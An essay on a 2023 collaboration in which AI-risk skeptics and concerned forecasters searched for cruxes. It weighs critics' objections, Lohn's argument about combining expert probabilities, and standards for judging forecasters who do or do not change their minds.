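A group can lose its advantage over a single person when its members move toward each other's views. Bostrom and colleagues describe Condorcet's jury theorem, according to which large groups tend toward the right answer if each member is right more than half the time and their errors are uncorrelated. Suppose eleven people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If they decide independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If ten of them copy whoever speaks first, they will always agree, but they will be right only 60% of the time.

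Looking for cruxes can be worthwhile even if nobody changes their mind, so the critic is wrong to assume that its value lies in bringing people into agreement. The 2023 exercise showed that the two groups would mostly draw different conclusions from the same events by 2030, which is a reason not to expect the next AI benchmark to settle the argument. It also left each side able to summarize the other's case, though a reading list and a good seminar might have achieved that with fewer resources.

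The collaboration's most distinctive product was a set of recorded commitments, in which 22 people wrote down what they would conclude from dozens of events. Before 2023, a skeptic could claim to have expected any alarming event all along, and a concerned person could do the same with any reassuring one. The commitments are much less useful if nobody checks them against what happens, and so far nobody appears to have done so.

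### What the critics get right

If everyone had worked the median hours for their group, the participants would have spent about 1,200 hours on the search, or thirty weeks of one person's full-time work, not counting staff time. They found one question that stood out, which should close about one percentage point of the gap between Blake and Yael. That much effort may be worthwhile for a dispute about human extinction, but it wouldn't be for most disagreements between colleagues.

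Requiring cruxes to resolve by 2030 also favors some beliefs over others. A person who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s, or whose view rests on the goals a superintelligent system would have, has few good cruxes to offer. Judging people by the quality of their cruxes would penalize this person for having a theory about the distant future, even if the theory was right. The skeptics' case also depends heavily on questions that are just as hard to settle by a deadline, such as those about lethal technology or the resources needed to kill everyone.

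People can also choose cruxes for show, by naming a red flag that they are sure will never appear. Asking them how likely it is quickly reveals this, but not whether someone has named a minor consideration and kept their real crux private.

Lohn's objection is more fundamental, because he doubts that experts should try to agree on a single probability. He imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe, each with independent evidence. If the rest of their confidence is ignorance, rather than evidence against a catastrophe, their combined support for one is 32%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, one standard rule for combining them gives 4.2%. The combined figure can therefore be higher or lower than either expert's, depending on whether the rest is ignorance or contrary evidence, and readers can't tell which from the probabilities alone.

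He also separates distrust of a witness from evidence of innocence. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone, the remaining 20% isn't evidence of either guilt or innocence. Similarly, Blake's list of failed predictions is a reason to discount theoretical arguments for extinction, but it isn't direct evidence that AI is safe. A skeptic needs some other reason to start from a very low probability, and two people might find that reason sooner if they asked each other about the evidence on each side instead of comparing their overall probabilities.

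Lohn acknowledges that the rules for combining such judgments can conflict and sometimes produce strange results. His objection is a reason to ask people more questions about their forecasts, and a reason against treating convergence on one number as the goal. It therefore weakens the critic's argument as much as it weakens the case for the 2023 method.

### How to judge someone who doesn't move

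A person who names a crux can reasonably keep the same forecast while waiting for the answer. Consistent forecasters can't expect their forecasts to move in a particular direction, so observers shouldn't demand that the forecasts do so.

A long record of forecasts can reveal more. Alice gives a 35% chance to the event that would take her from 20% to 28%. If she made twenty forecasts like this on unrelated subjects, about seven of the events should happen, and she should move up by roughly eight points each time. If she never moved, either her conditional forecasts were wrong or she wasn't using them. One dispute about AI, with most of its questions still open, is far too little evidence for that judgment.

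An observer can detect incoherence immediately. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a 10% chance that a meeting will end by 5:30, and a 50% chance of leaving work on time if it does, but only a 1% chance of leaving on time overall. The first two numbers imply an overall chance of at least 5%. Such mistakes are ordinary, and most people in the exercise avoided or corrected them. Declining to fix one after someone points it out is worse, because the person's stated cruxes then have no definite meaning.

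Someone who expects to become more worried, but doesn't become more worried now, is usually making the same kind of mistake. Elga describes an exception. Bob knows that by midnight he will be drunk and confident that he can drive, and he shouldn't adopt that confidence in the afternoon. Likewise, a skeptic who expects to give in to social pressure after two months among worried people can refuse to become more worried in advance. But they should be able to explain why they distrust their future judgment, and they shouldn't use this exception to ignore changes of mind that they expect evidence to cause.

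It is also a mistake to conclude that the other side reasons badly only because it reached a different conclusion. Seven of the nine skeptics who considered the question wouldn't change their forecasts at all if three leading alignment researchers halved their own estimates of the risk. Gus, one of the skeptics, said it would depend on why the researchers had changed their minds, which is sensible. Giving the change no weight at all is harder to defend, since something would presumably have caused it.

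People who keep their own forecasts can still take the disagreement into account when they act. Bostrom and colleagues consider a step that any one of several well-meaning people could take on behalf of everyone. Suppose the step is harmful, and each of five people has a 16% chance of misjudging it as beneficial. If each acts on their own judgment, there is about a 58% chance that somebody will take it. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position be less willing to act alone, which they can do without agreeing that they are wrong.

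The clearest fault would be to accept that a named crux has resolved and then keep the same view. Even then, the person deserves a chance to explain. Other evidence may have pushed the opposite way, or the event may have happened in a way that made it less informative, as when an AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by a different route from the one Christiano had worried about. A good explanation identifies that evidence or difference, and the person should apply the same standard when a result favors their side. If they dismiss every unwelcome result because the question was badly worded but count every welcome one in full, an observer can fairly conclude that the cruxes were never real.

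Moving too much deserves the same scrutiny as moving too little. Some concerned participants lowered their forecasts sharply in response to political news, though the group had expected policy changes to make little difference. They may have been right to move, but if so, their earlier conditional forecasts were wrong. Praising them as open-minded while criticizing a skeptic who moved exactly as far as they had said they would rewards movement for its own sake.
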